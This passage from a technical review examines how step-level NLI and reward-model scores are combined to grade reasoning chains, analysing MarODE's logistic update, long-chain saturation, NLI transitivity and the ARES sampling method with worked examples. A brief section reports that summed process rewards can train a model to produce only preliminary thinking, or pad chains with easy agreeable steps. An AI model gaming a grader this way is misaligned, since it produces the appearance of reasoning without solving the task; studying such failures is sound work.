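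Xia and colleagues also scored solutions for redundancy, meaning steps that are correct but unnecessary. For redundancy, the worst-step rule takes the highest score. The arithmetic mean beat this rule for all seven versions, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. Xia and colleagues suggest that the redundancy scores are less accurate and that averaging reduces the noise. This fits the pattern that the worst-step rule needs reliable step scores.

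Reasoning models used as graders give another example. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) has models write out their reasoning about each step before judging it, and reports that a rule called mean_logit works better than the minimum for them. For trained reward models, the same paper found the reverse. These are the average results for choosing one of eight solutions, where choosing at random would give 38.2%:

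| Reward model | Minimum | mean_logit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 45.8% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 48.2% | 43.8% |

False alarms on correct steps may explain the difference. The reasoning models missed more correct solutions when they judged step by step than when they judged the whole solution at once. The solutions had about ten steps each, so even occasional false alarms would often lower the minimum score.

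The mean_logit rule, from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), averages the steps' log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. It gives 0.30 for the entailment probabilities of the worked chain. The formula printed in the 2025 paper omits the logarithm, possibly because of a misprint, and averages the plain odds. A grader using the formula as printed could never give a score below 0.5, and it would give the worked chain 0.999 despite the contradiction in step 4.

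Some reward models work best when the last step's score is used as the score for the whole chain. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) found that this beat both the minimum and the product of the step scores. Researchers can train a reward model by completing a partial solution many times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. Each step score then predicts the final outcome. The last score works better because it already takes the whole solution into account, and there is little reason to multiply overlapping predictions.

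*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern in several reward models. The last score worked better for models trained on such predictions, while the product and minimum worked better for models trained on judgments of each step by people or language models. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* also found that the last score did poorly for models trained on human labels.

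NLI probabilities are judgments of individual steps against their premises, not predictions of how the chain will end. The last-step rule would give the worked chain 0.01, but only because the error comes last. If the chain then added "The museum bought The Harbour before 1950", which follows from the source, the rule could give the chain about 0.95 despite the contradiction in the previous step.

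## Combining steps by cumulative odds and the logistic differential equation

The worst-step rule, the product and the averages summarise a finished list of step scores. Another approach keeps a running total, to which each step adds evidence for or against the chain being coherent, and the total after the last step is the chain score. Nandi and colleagues call this total directional consistency, and it contributes a sixth of the score in their method, MarODE. The other components measure how smoothly the steps follow one another, how much they repeat and how well they match the evidence.

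Nandi and colleagues start from products of NLI probabilities and derive a differential equation. In the derivation, they replace one quantity with another, which accounts for almost all of the difference between their score and a plain product of odds.

### From products to log-odds

Take the entailment and contradiction probabilities of the first i steps and multiply each kind separately:

E = e₁ × e₂ × … × eᵢ and C = c₁ × c₂ × … × cᵢ.

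If the verdicts are independent, E is the probability that every link in the chain is an entailment, and C is the probability that every link is a contradiction. Their ratio, O = E/C, is the cumulative odds. A new step multiplies O by its own ratio e/c, so on a logarithmic scale the evidence adds up:

log O (after the step) = log O (before the step) + log(e/c).

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns log-odds into a number between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for log-odds of 0, 0.88 for 2 and 0.993 for 5. Applied here, it gives the score

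p = σ(log O) = E/(E + C).

Before the first step there is no evidence, so log O is 0 and p is 0.5. Nandi and colleagues call this method a multiplicative update and compare their own update with it.

### Replacing the log-ratio

MarODE does not add up log(e/c) itself. Nandi and colleagues replace it with a multiple of the rescaled signed step score:

log(e/c) ≈ k(S − ½), where S = (e − c + 1)/2.

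Here k is a constant, and S − ½ is half of e − c. They argue that the replacement keeps the qualitative behaviour of the log-ratio. The two sides do always have the same sign, but their sizes can be very different. A k of about 10 makes them match for steps 1, 3 and 4 of the worked chain, but the neutral step 2 would need a k of 315.

An exact formula connects the two quantities:

e − c = (1 − n) × tanh(½ log(e/c)).

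Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest around 0. It limits the contribution of confident verdicts, whose log-ratios can grow without bound. The factor 1 − n shrinks the contribution of neutral steps. For step 2, tanh gives 0.905 and 1 − n is 0.021, so their product, e − c, is 0.019.

This makes the replacement a new rule rather than an approximation, and a better one for neutral steps. When e and c are both tiny, their ratio is unreliable, as explained earlier. The log-ratio still gives it full weight, while e − c is close to zero, so the ratio has little effect.

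### The differential equation and its exact solution

Nandi and colleagues next treat the step number as continuous time, t. During each step, the log-odds change at the constant rate ρ(S − ½), where the constant ρ (rho) sets how strongly each step counts. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the score itself changes at the rate

dp/dt = ρ(S − ½)p(1 − p), starting from p = 0.5.

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it fills its habitat. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so p changes more slowly as it approaches either limit and never crosses it.

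MarODE solves the equation numerically with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which estimates the rate of change at four points within each step and takes a weighted average. The value of p after the last step is the directional consistency score.

The numerical method is unnecessary, because the equation has an exact solution. Let L be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Then dL/dt = ρ(S − ½), and the right-hand side is constant within a step. If each step takes one unit of time, it adds ρ(S − ½) to L, which equals (ρ/2)(e − c). Adding up the steps and converting back gives

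p = σ((ρ/2) × Σ(e − c)).

For a single step with e = 1 and ρ = 1, this formula gives 0.622459 and one Runge–Kutta step gives 0.622455. Changing the time step only multiplies ρ by a constant.

The order of the step scores does not affect the result, because addition gives the same total in any order. A contradiction therefore counts the same wherever it appears in the list. Rearranging the text of a chain can still change its score, since MarODE compares each step with the one before it, and the verdict on a step can change when the preceding step does.

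Evolutionary game theory uses the same equation, under the name of the replicator equation, for two types that compete for a share of a population. The fitter type's share p grows in proportion to p(1 − p) and to its advantage in fitness. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, showed that the version with separate generations has the same form as Bayes' theorem. The population shares take the place of the prior probabilities, and fitness takes the place of the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. If the two fitnesses are e and c, Harper's formula for one generation is

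new p = pe / (pe + (1 − p)c),

which is exactly the multiplicative update. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes the continuous equation in similar terms, with a type's excess fitness as the rate at which evidence accumulates and log-odds as the natural scale.

The two updates therefore follow the same rule and differ only in the evidence they use. Substituting log(e/c) for ρ(S − ½) in the differential equation gives exactly E/(E + C), and multiplying the odds by exp(ρ(e − c)/2) at each step gives MarODE's score without a differential equation. The smoothness that Nandi and colleagues attribute to continuous time comes from limiting each step's contribution to at most ρ/2 in either direction.

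### The worked chain under both updates

The table follows the score through the worked chain, with ρ = 1:

| Step | log(e/c) | Multiplicative score so far | (e − c)/2 | Differential equation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bought before 1950 | +4.55 | 0.990 | +0.470 | 0.615 |
| 2. First painting in 1931 | +3.00 | 0.9995 | +0.0095 | 0.618 |
| 3. Bought between 1931 and 1950 | +4.50 | 0.99999 | +0.445 | 0.716 |
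| 4. Bought in 1962 | −4.57 | 0.999 | −0.480 | 0.609 |

The multiplicative update gives the chain a score of 0.999 even though step 4 flatly contradicts the source. The contradiction cancels only the support from step 3, so the support from steps 1 and 2 remains. Step 2 adds 3.0 to the log-odds, two-thirds as much as step 1, although the NLI model assigns almost all of the probability for that step to neutral.

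The differential equation gives a score of 0.61. The main improvement is that step 2 now adds about 0.01. The contradiction lowers the score modestly, from 0.72 to 0.61, compared with a drop from 0.99 to 0.03 under the worst-step rule applied to 1 − c.

Swapping the tiny values of e and c in step 2 would lower the chain's multiplicative score from 0.999 to 0.81, but the differential equation's score only from 0.61 to 0.60.

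Raising ρ from 4 to 10 raises the worked chain's score from 0.86 to 0.99. One argument for 4 is that log(e/c) is close to 4(S − ½) when a verdict has no neutral probability and is nearly evenly split. An argument for 10 is that it best matches the log-ratios of the confident steps. The chain scores above 0.5 for any positive ρ because its signed step scores add up to 0.889, a positive number.

Nandi and colleagues describe ρ only as a rate constant. They give no value for it or for the time step in their description of the method or in the instructions for their code, *Markovian ODE-Guided Scoring for Offline Reasoning Trace Evaluation*. To reproduce a score, a reader has to find both values in the code itself.

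These calculations use the worked chain's probabilities, for which the premise is the source plus all earlier steps. MarODE uses only the previous step as the premise. Step 1 would then have nothing to be compared with, steps 2 and 3 would be neutral, and step 4 would still contradict step 3. The score would be about σ(−0.48), or 0.38, which is more sensible for a chain with a false ending. But without step 4, the chain would score about 0.5, no better than three unrelated statements.

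### The case for bounded evidence

Nandi and colleagues prefer the differential equation because multiplication can be brittle on long chains, where it magnifies small local changes and the score quickly becomes extreme. The formulas above support this for neutral steps. Suppose a chain has ten neutral steps, and the log-ratio of each is equally likely to be +3 or −3. About three times in four, the multiplicative score will be above 0.997 or below 0.003 by chance. If the same steps have signed scores of +0.019 or −0.019, the differential equation always gives a score between 0.47 and 0.53.

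Overconfidence also affects e − c less than it affects the log-ratio. In the earlier temperature scaling example, dividing the logits by 2 halves the log-ratio, from 4.6 to 2.3, but lowers e − c by only about a quarter, from 0.94 to 0.69.

The differential equation also leaves some room to compare good chains with each other. Ten steps like step 1 give a multiplicative score that differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this score to exactly 1, so two good chains of different quality get the same score. The differential equation gives those ten steps 0.991.

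Nandi and colleagues also give a weaker argument for their choice. They cite work on neural differential equations, in which a neural network sets the rate of change, as evidence that continuous systems behave predictably under suitable constraints. In one of the papers they cite, *Stable Neural Flows*, Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2020) warn that without constraints these systems can be unstable, sensitive to small changes in the input and even chaotic. Their own system is stable because they make its state move downhill on an energy function until it settles at a minimum.

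For any fixed S, we can write MarODE's equation in the same downhill form. The minimum is at p = 1 if S is above ½ and at p = 0 if S is below ½. Stability in this sense means that the score settles at complete certainty, which Nandi and colleagues dislike in the multiplicative update.

They cite *On Convergence Conditions of Gaussian Belief Propagation* by Su and Wu (2015) for the claim that multiplicative rules are sensitive to noise, order and local inconsistencies. That paper studies an algorithm in which the parts of a network repeatedly exchange messages, and the conditions under which their estimates converge. A reasoning chain needs only one pass, so there is nothing to converge. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the final multiplicative score is no more sensitive to order than the sum in MarODE.

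### Seven simulated chains

To compare the updates, Nandi and colleagues simulated seven sequences of NLI probabilities and plotted the score after each step. The sequences were consistently supportive, consistently contradictory, unverifiable, flipping, oscillating, gradually drifting and extremely certain. The score changes smoothly under the differential equation and more sharply under the multiplicative update. They report the greatest volatility for the flipping and extremely certain sequences, and conclude that the differential equation is better suited to tracking reasoning.

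Since both updates have exact formulas, we can work out the final scores directly. The probabilities below are invented to fit the seven descriptions, with ten steps in each chain and ρ = 1:

| Scenario | Probabilities (e, n, c) | Differential equation | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) throughout | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Contradictory | (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) throughout | 0.012 | 0.000 |
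| Unverifiable | (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) throughout | 0.512 | 0.999 |
| Flipping | Five supportive, then five contradictory | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Oscillating | Supportive and contradictory in turn | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Drifting | From supportive to contradictory in equal stages | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Extremely certain | (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) throughout | 0.993 | 1.000 |

The updates give materially different final scores only for the unverifiable chain. In the flipping chain, the differential equation has reached 0.90 after five steps, while the multiplicative update has practically reached 1. But MarODE uses only the last value as the score, so how smoothly the score reaches that value doesn't affect the grade.

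Both updates also give the same score to three different chains. The first has five sound steps followed only by contradictions, the second switches between support and contradiction at every step, and the third moves gradually from support to contradiction. A person would want to grade these chains differently, and would probably not place any of them halfway between good and bad.

The simulated sequences have no labels for reasoning quality, so they cannot show which update grades chains more accurately. A test on real chains would run MarODE once with each update and compare both sets of scores with planted errors or human ratings. The paper's tables do not include this test. They compare MarODE with other methods and with versions of itself that omit entire components. Even the version that keeps only the quality component gives equal weight to directional consistency and the redundancy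 measure, so it does not isolate directional consistency.

Nandi and colleagues also note that MarODE scores have a smooth, symmetrical distribution across chains, which they attribute to the continuous update. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that such distributions arise when a score combines several weakly related factors. The second explanation seems more likely because directional consistency makes up only a sixth of the total score.

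### Long chains

Bounding each step's contribution does not bound the sum, so long chains drift towards 0 or 1. These are the scores with ρ = 1 for different lengths and average signed step scores:

| Average e − c | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.9997 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.993 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

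A 50-step chain with 30 certain entailments and 20 certain contradictions has an average e − c of 0.2 but scores 0.993. A perfect four-step chain, with e − c = 1 at every step, scores only 0.88, because four steps can add at most 2 to the log-odds.

A single error barely changes the score. Twenty steps at e − c = 0.8 score 0.9997, and adding one step at −0.95 lowers this to 0.9995. This lowers the full MarODE score by about 0.00003 through this component. A 21-step chain with these step values falls below 0.5 only if at least ten steps are contradictions, and with nine it scores 0.63.

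The multiplicative update does no better. If the 20 good steps have probabilities of (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) and the bad one has (0.01, 0.03, 0.96), the log-odds come to 52, and the score is 1 to more than 20 decimal places.

Apart from rounding, saturation does not affect the ranking of chains by directional consistency alone. The logistic function is increasing, so ranking by p is the same as ranking by the sum of e − c. Somers' D would therefore be the same for any positive ρ, and for chains of equal length, the mean of the signed step scores would also give the same value. Saturation matters when a fixed threshold is applied to p, and when MarODE averages p with its other components.

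Errors that many steps share also build up. Suppose word overlap leads the NLI model to overstate e − c by 0.1 at every step. Over 50 steps, this adds 2.5 to the log-odds and raises a score of 0.5 to 0.92. Random errors partly cancel, so if the error in each signed score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the log-odds after 50 steps have a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

A sum also rewards extra steps. A repeated sentence entails itself, so each repetition adds nearly ρ/2 to the log-odds. MarODE's redundancy measure partly offsets this by penalising steps that share words, but it would miss a paraphrase in different words.

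In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when they trained language models with a process reward model. The value of a step is usually the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, so its possible range grows with the number of steps. One of their examples had three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Using the sum made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, which teaches a model to write only the thinking without solving the problem.

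Training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. When Cheng and colleagues used the lowest remaining reward instead, the range stayed fixed, and the models performed about as well as models trained on checked answers, in about 30% as many training steps. These rewards are not NLI probabilities, and Nandi and colleagues use MarODE to grade finished chains, not to train models. But training a model to raise its directional consistency would similarly reward adding easy, agreeable steps.

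Dividing the sum by the number of steps would stop the saturation. The mean_logit rule described earlier does this with each step's own log-odds. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* compared that rule with six others on real mathematical solutions scored by reward models. The product worked well in weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. The minimum worked well for choosing a single best solution. The paper used those two rules in its main experiments. However, averaging brings back the dilution of bad steps. In the 21-step example, the contradiction lowers the average signed score only from 0.80 to 0.72.

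### What the odds compare

The score E/(E + C) compares only two descriptions of a chain, one in which every link is an entailment and one in which every link is a contradiction. Most faulty chains fit neither. The worked chain has four steps with three possible labels each, which gives 81 possible patterns of verdicts. If the verdicts are independent, the correct pattern (entailment, neutral, entailment, contradiction) is also the most likely, with a probability of 0.81. The two patterns that the score compares have a combined probability of 0.00017. The multiplicative update gives 0.999 because the all-entailment pattern is much more probable than the all-contradiction pattern.

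A chain in which every step contradicts the one before it would also be strange. For example: "The museum bought The Harbour before 1950. It bought it in 1962. It bought it before 1950." The first and third sentences agree, because two contradictions in a row can lead back to the original claim. Ruling out this kind of chain gives little evidence about whether an ordinary chain contains an error.

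Adding log-odds makes sense when many pieces of evidence bear on one question with a single answer. Suppose four independent, equally reliable documents address whether the museum bought The Harbour before 1950. If three support the claim and one disputes it, it is reasonable to lean towards the claim. The ratio for each document should compare how likely the document is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false.

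The steps of an argument depend on one another, so they are not independent evidence for a single fact. Three good steps do not make up for a fourth that contradicts them, and later steps may depend on the faulty one. The differential equation reduces the weight of each piece of evidence but still adds the pieces up in the same way.

Nandi and colleagues mainly study fact-checking, which looks closer to the case with several documents. Their prompt tells the model to restate the claim first, then reason from the evidence towards a verdict. In their example, the claim is that a Georgia election worker threw away a ballot. Later steps explain that the worker discarded voter instructions and that the paper was smaller than a ballot. MarODE compares each step with its neighbour rather than with the claim, and a careful reader would label many of those pairs neutral. If a step that refutes the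 claim comes directly after the restatement, the pair is a contradiction and the score falls, even though a fact-check is supposed to refute false claims.

### Which step has to entail which

The derivation in the paper's appendix defines a link's entailment probability as the probability that the later step entails the earlier one. This is the backward comparison described earlier, which can reward invented detail. The main text describes the NLI model's probabilities for each step only as "with respect to" the previous one, which fits either direction. The instructions for the code describe a belief update but don't specify which step is the premise.

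If the program follows the appendix, the effect on the score can be large. Take five steps:

1. The museum bought The Harbour.
2. It bought The Harbour before 1950.
3. It bought The Harbour in 1937.
4. It bought The Harbour on 3 May 1937.
5. It bought The Harbour on 3 May 1937 for £400.

Each step entails the one before it but does not follow from it. With e − c at 0.95 for each of the four links and ρ = 1, the backward comparison gives this chain 0.87. If the list is reversed, it starts with the exact date and price and ends with the bare fact of the purchase. Every step then follows from the previous one, but all four links are neutral under the backward comparison, which gives about 0.5. With the forward comparison, the original list scores about 0.5 and the reversed list scores 0.87.

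Contradictions affect the score about equally in both directions, so a test with planted contradictions might not show which direction the program uses. A quick check is to score a pair in which only one sentence entails the other, such as "The museum bought The Harbour in 1937" followed by "The museum bought The Harbour before 1950". With ρ = 1, a forward comparison should give about 0.62 and a backward one about 0.5.

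## Scoring steps whose premises are themselves in doubt

Suppose we add the fifth step considered earlier, "So it was bought after 1950," to the worked chain. An NLI model that takes step 4, with its false date of 1962, as the premise should label this an entailment, even though the source contradicts it. Step 5 is a propagated error, a step that follows from an earlier step that is wrong.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* gives an example in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, x, and the fraction equals 2/5. A model miscopies this as x/(3x − 7) = 3/5, multiplies out wrongly to get 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. The last step follows correctly from the equation before it, but the right answer is 14. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore call a step correct only if its logic is right and its premises are correct.

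Every propagated error comes from an earlier error of another kind, so a grader that only checks whether the whole chain is valid can ignore propagated errors. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues) defines a chain as valid if every step follows from the question and the earlier steps. By that definition, the error in step 4 already makes the chain invalid, whatever the verdict on step 5. Propagated errors matter when a grader averages the step scores, identifies which steps to trust, or mainly assesses the conclusion.

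A language model asked to check the whole chain can also miss errors. Ling and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 50 sound and 50 faulty chains from each of six datasets. Without examples in the prompt, it approved at least 96% of the sound chains but caught no more than 6% of the faulty ones. The model is now old, but the result explains why they and others turned to checking one step at a time.

### Which relations carry over

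Checking steps one at a time works only if the verdicts can be put together afterwards. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, set out what the label for A and B, and the label for B and C, imply about A and C:

| A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction |
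| Entailment | Neutral | Any label |
| Neutral | Entailment | Entailment or neutral |
| Neutral | Contradiction | Contradiction or neutral |
| Neutral | Neutral | Any label |
| Contradiction | Any label | Any label |

If A entails B and B is neutral towards C, A may entail C, contradict it or be neutral towards it. For example, let A be "The museum bought The Harbour in 1937" and B be "The museum bought The Harbour before 1950". B is neutral towards the claims that the museum bought it in the 1930s, that the museum bought it after 1940, and that it is a watercolour. A entails the first, contradicts the second and is neutral towards the third.

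The first row of the table makes deduction possible, and it also holds for joined premises. If the source entails step 1, and the source and step 1 together entail step 2, then the source entails step 2. Repeating this argument shows that the source entails the conclusion, as long as no link is neutral.

The three labels throw away information that would sometimes settle the outcome. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, use seven relations instead:

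| Relation | Example | NLI label |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | Entailment |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | Entailment |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | Neutral |
| Negation (exactly one applies) | human, nonhuman | Contradiction |
| Alternation (at most one applies) | cat, dog | Contradiction |
| Cover (at least one applies) | animal, nonhuman | Neutral |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | Neutral |

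"Fish" and "human" are alternatives, and "nonhuman" is the negation of "human", so being a fish entails being nonhuman. Two contradictions in a row produce an entailment, which we could not have inferred from the three labels. But 17 of the 49 possible combinations still leave more than one relation open. When MacCartney and Manning joined relations chosen at random, they lost all information about how the first expression related to the last after only five joins on average. The loss comes from the noisy links, since a chain made up entirely of forward entailments loses nothing, however long it is.

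Real NLI models do not always follow these rules. Li and colleagues tested a model that scored about 90% on photo captions. In about 46% of the triples where it predicted that A entails B and B contradicts C, it did not predict that A contradicts C. An older model made this mistake when A was "John is on a train to Berlin", B was "John is traveling to Berlin" and C was "John is having lunch in Berlin". Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, also found inconsistent results when a model had to combine two inferences, the first of which depended on a verb such as "know" or "hope".

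*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better consistency for DeBERTa-Large-MNLI. Entailment was transitive in 97.0% of the cases they checked, and 92.8% of contradictions held in both directions. However, their texts were short answers to the same question, which are easier to compare than the steps of an argument. A chain of 20 entailments has 19 joins, and even if each held 97% of the time, all of them would hold only 56% of the time, assuming independent failures.

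### High probabilities do not carry over

Entailment in NLI only requires the hypothesis to be most likely true, and this weaker relation does not carry from one step to the next as strict entailment does. Suppose a museum has 100 seascapes, of which 95 are oil paintings and five are watercolours by Marsh, who has no other work there. In this museum, a painting by Marsh is certain to be a seascape, and a seascape has a 95% chance of being in oil, but a painting by Marsh has no chance of being in oil.

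This is a problem for one way of making NLI models more consistent. Li and colleagues add a penalty during training when a model breaks the rules in the first table, which removed nearly all the violations. For two entailments in a row, the penalty disappears only if

e(A, C) ≥ e(A, B) × e(B, C).

For the Marsh paintings, this would require a probability of at least 0.95 for a claim that is certainly false. The rule is suitable if the model's probabilities express confidence in strict entailment, but not if they express how likely the hypothesis is.

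Keeping A in the premise solves the problem, because nobody who knows that a seascape is by Marsh would infer that it is in oil. By the chain rule of probability,

Pr(C given A) ≥ Pr(B given A) × Pr(C given A and B).

If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.95 given all the earlier text, the last step has a probability of at least about 0.60. But the earlier text includes any false steps, and an error that follows from them will look sound. A grader therefore needs to keep the earlier steps in the premise and have some way to discount the false ones.

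### Sampling the premises with ARES

ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), the method in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, lets an earlier step into the premise only as often as its own score warrants. A single run goes as follows:

1. Keep each source sentence with a preset probability, such as 0.95 or 1.
2. Find the entailment probability of the first step, using only the sentences kept.
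3. Keep that step with a probability equal to the result, as if tossing a weighted coin.
4. Score the next step against everything kept so far, toss again, and continue to the end of the chain.

Each step's score is the average of the entailment probabilities it received over many runs. The paper's algorithm is a more reliable guide to implementing ARES than its equations, two of which contain small errors. One gives a source sentence with a preset probability of p a chance of p(1 − p) of staying in the premise. The other leaves out the runs that drop a step.

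For the worked chain we can calculate the averages directly. Assume that the source sentences always stay in. Step 3, which dates the purchase to between 1931 and 1950, has an entailment probability of 0.90 if the premise includes step 2 and 0.03 if it does not. Step 2 scores 0.02, so the score for step 3 is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.05.

Likewise, let step 5 have a probability of 0.95 with step 4 in the premise and 0.01 without it. Step 4 itself scores 0.01.

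| Step | All earlier text as premise | ARES |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bought before 1950 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. First painting in 1931 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3. Bought between 1931 and 1950 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4. Bought in 1962 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5. Bought after 1950 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

ARES detects the propagated error in step 5. It also rejects step 3, which is fair if the model invented the 1931 date but unfair if the model had learned the date as a fact. Under most other rules, a neutral verdict lowers only the score of the step that receives it, but under ARES it also lowers the score of every step that relies on that step. If the grader can confirm the date, adding it to the source sentences brings step 3's score back to 0.90.

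The ARES experiments used a prompted GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-4B to judge each step, rather than a small NLI model. The judgment was either yes or no, or a rating on a seven-point scale from "very likely" (1.0) through "neutral" (0.5) to "very unlikely" (0). On that scale, a neutral step stays in the premise half the time, and step 3 would score about 0.47.

When ARES drops a step, it ignores the step instead of assuming it is false, so the average is not quite the probability that the later step is true. A perfect model of likelihood would not need the sampling, because it could compute the probability of any step directly from the source. The case for ARES is that real models make short inferences more reliably than long ones, so the intermediate steps help if they are sound.

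ARES also has some of the product rule's bias against long chains. If every step scores 0.95 when the previous step is in the premise and close to 0 when it is missing, the kth step scores about 0.95 to the power of k. That score falls below 0.5 at the 14th step, even if the whole chain is sound.

### What the sampling theorem guarantees

Calculating the averages exactly takes too long for most chains. The last of 20 steps has 19 earlier ones that may be in or out, which makes 524,288 possible premises even if the source sentences always stay in. The ARES paper proves that a much smaller random sample is enough. For m steps, the number of runs N has to satisfy

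N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in a score and δ is the acceptable chance that any score in the chain exceeds it. For 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, log(40/0.05) is 6.68. Dividing by 0.02 gives 334.2, so 335 runs suffice.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²). With 335 runs, this bound is about 0.0025 per step, or just under 0.05 in total for 20 steps. Doubling the chain's length requires only 34 more runs, but halving the acceptable error ε quadruples the number of runs.

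The paper overstates the result by calling it a certified guarantee of a step's soundness. The theorem bounds the gap between the sampled score and the score that infinitely many runs would give, but not the entailment model's errors. A useless model that gave every step 0.9 whatever the premise would still satisfy the theorem, because every run would return the same score.

### How well ARES finds faulty steps

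The researchers test ARES on four benchmarks. PRMBench has mathematical solutions in original and altered versions, and DeltaBench has very long chains of reasoning. They built the other two to produce propagated errors. ClaimTrees gives a model rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG" and a chain that applies them in sequence, but omits one rule the chain needs. CaptainCookRecipes removes an ingredient from a recipe, so every step that depends on it becomes unsound.

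The table compares ARES with three alternatives that use the same language model. One judges each step against all earlier text, one judges it against the source alone, and the third is a plain judge that reads the whole chain and marks every step at once. The scores are macro-F1:

| Benchmark | Model | ARES | All earlier text | Source only | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 64.3 |
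| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 63.6 | 64.1 | 53.0 | 67.5 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 69.9 | 59.4 | 38.1 |
| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 49.8 | 50.6 | 57.9 | 49.4 |
| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 90.3 | 49.1 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 72.3 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 50.2 |
| Recipes | GPT-4o-mini | 63.3 | 42.8 | 58.9 | 53.0 |
| Recipes | Qwen3-4B | 51.7 | 38.4 | 36.7 | 36.6 |

ARES's large gains are on the two benchmarks built for the purpose. On PRMBench, the plain judge matched ARES with GPT-4o-mini and beat it with Qwen3-4B. On DeltaBench, ARES with GPT-4o-mini did barely better than using all the earlier text, and with Qwen3-4B it did worse. The paper also used scores from ROSCOE and ReCEval as baselines, and one of ROSCOE's was the best method on the recipes with Qwen3-4B, at 60.1.

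The paper's explanation is that errors propagate less in naturally occurring chains, and the labels do not always mark the errors that do propagate. If so, the DeltaBench result may understate what ARES can do, but it also suggests the problem ARES solves is less common in practice than in ClaimTrees.

A ClaimTrees example shows where the difference comes from. After two sound steps, the chain gets from AZ to SG using a rule that does not exist. The next step correctly applies a real rule to get from SG to C6. With all the earlier text as the premise, GPT-4o-mini gave this step 1.00. ARES, which had already dropped the claim about SG, gave the step 0.00.

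In longer chains, more steps come after the error, and the gap grows. These are results for GPT-4o-mini on ClaimTrees, with the source sentences always kept:

| Steps in chain | ARES | All earlier text | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3 | 67.3 | 80.3 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 53.8 | 75.0 |
| 20 | 97.8 | 44.0 | 58.6 |
| 30 | 97.1 | 38.7 | 48.2 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

A checker that gave every step the same verdict would score about 34 on the 50-step chains, so checking each step against all the earlier text is useless at that length. In another test, the researchers inserted invented rules that no later step relied on. ARES, the plain judge and the check against all earlier text all scored above 96. This is good evidence that ARES leads because it handles propagated errors better, not because it judges individual steps better.

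The pattern was similar when a process reward model replaced the language model. ARES raised the reward model's score on 10-step ClaimTrees chains from 59.4 to 73.3, but slightly lowered it on PRMBench (from 74.9 to 73.6) and on the recipes (from 55.2 to 54.3).

### Searching backwards for support

Kohli and colleagues also check whether a step's premises are themselves supported, but they use the backward search mentioned earlier instead of sampling. They treat the source as the first segment of the text and each step as another segment. A language model labels each step's relation to every earlier segment and every pair of earlier segments. The result is a hypergraph, a graph in which one link can start from several segments at once.

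The method then prunes the links. It drops neutral links and counts contradictions against the step they point to. It keeps a pair of premises only if the pair gives stronger support than either premise alone. It keeps links with the weaker label "implied" only if the nearest premise is one or two segments back, assuming that weak support from further away usually reflects only a shared topic. Entailments have no distance limit.

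At a step, the backward search needs only one premise set that works, which is the "or" part of what Kohli and colleagues call an AND–OR search. At a premise set it needs every member to have support of its own, which is the "and" part. A branch succeeds when it reaches the source. The outcome is one of three labels:

- **Supported:** at least one complete set of branches leads back to the source.
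- **Unsupported:** the step has candidate premises, but none of them can be traced all the way back.
- **Orphan:** the step has no usable premises at all.

In the worked chain, the source supports step 1. Step 2 is an orphan because nothing before it gives the 1931 date. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 together, but it is unsupported because step 2 is. Steps 4 and 5 fail because each contradicts step 1.

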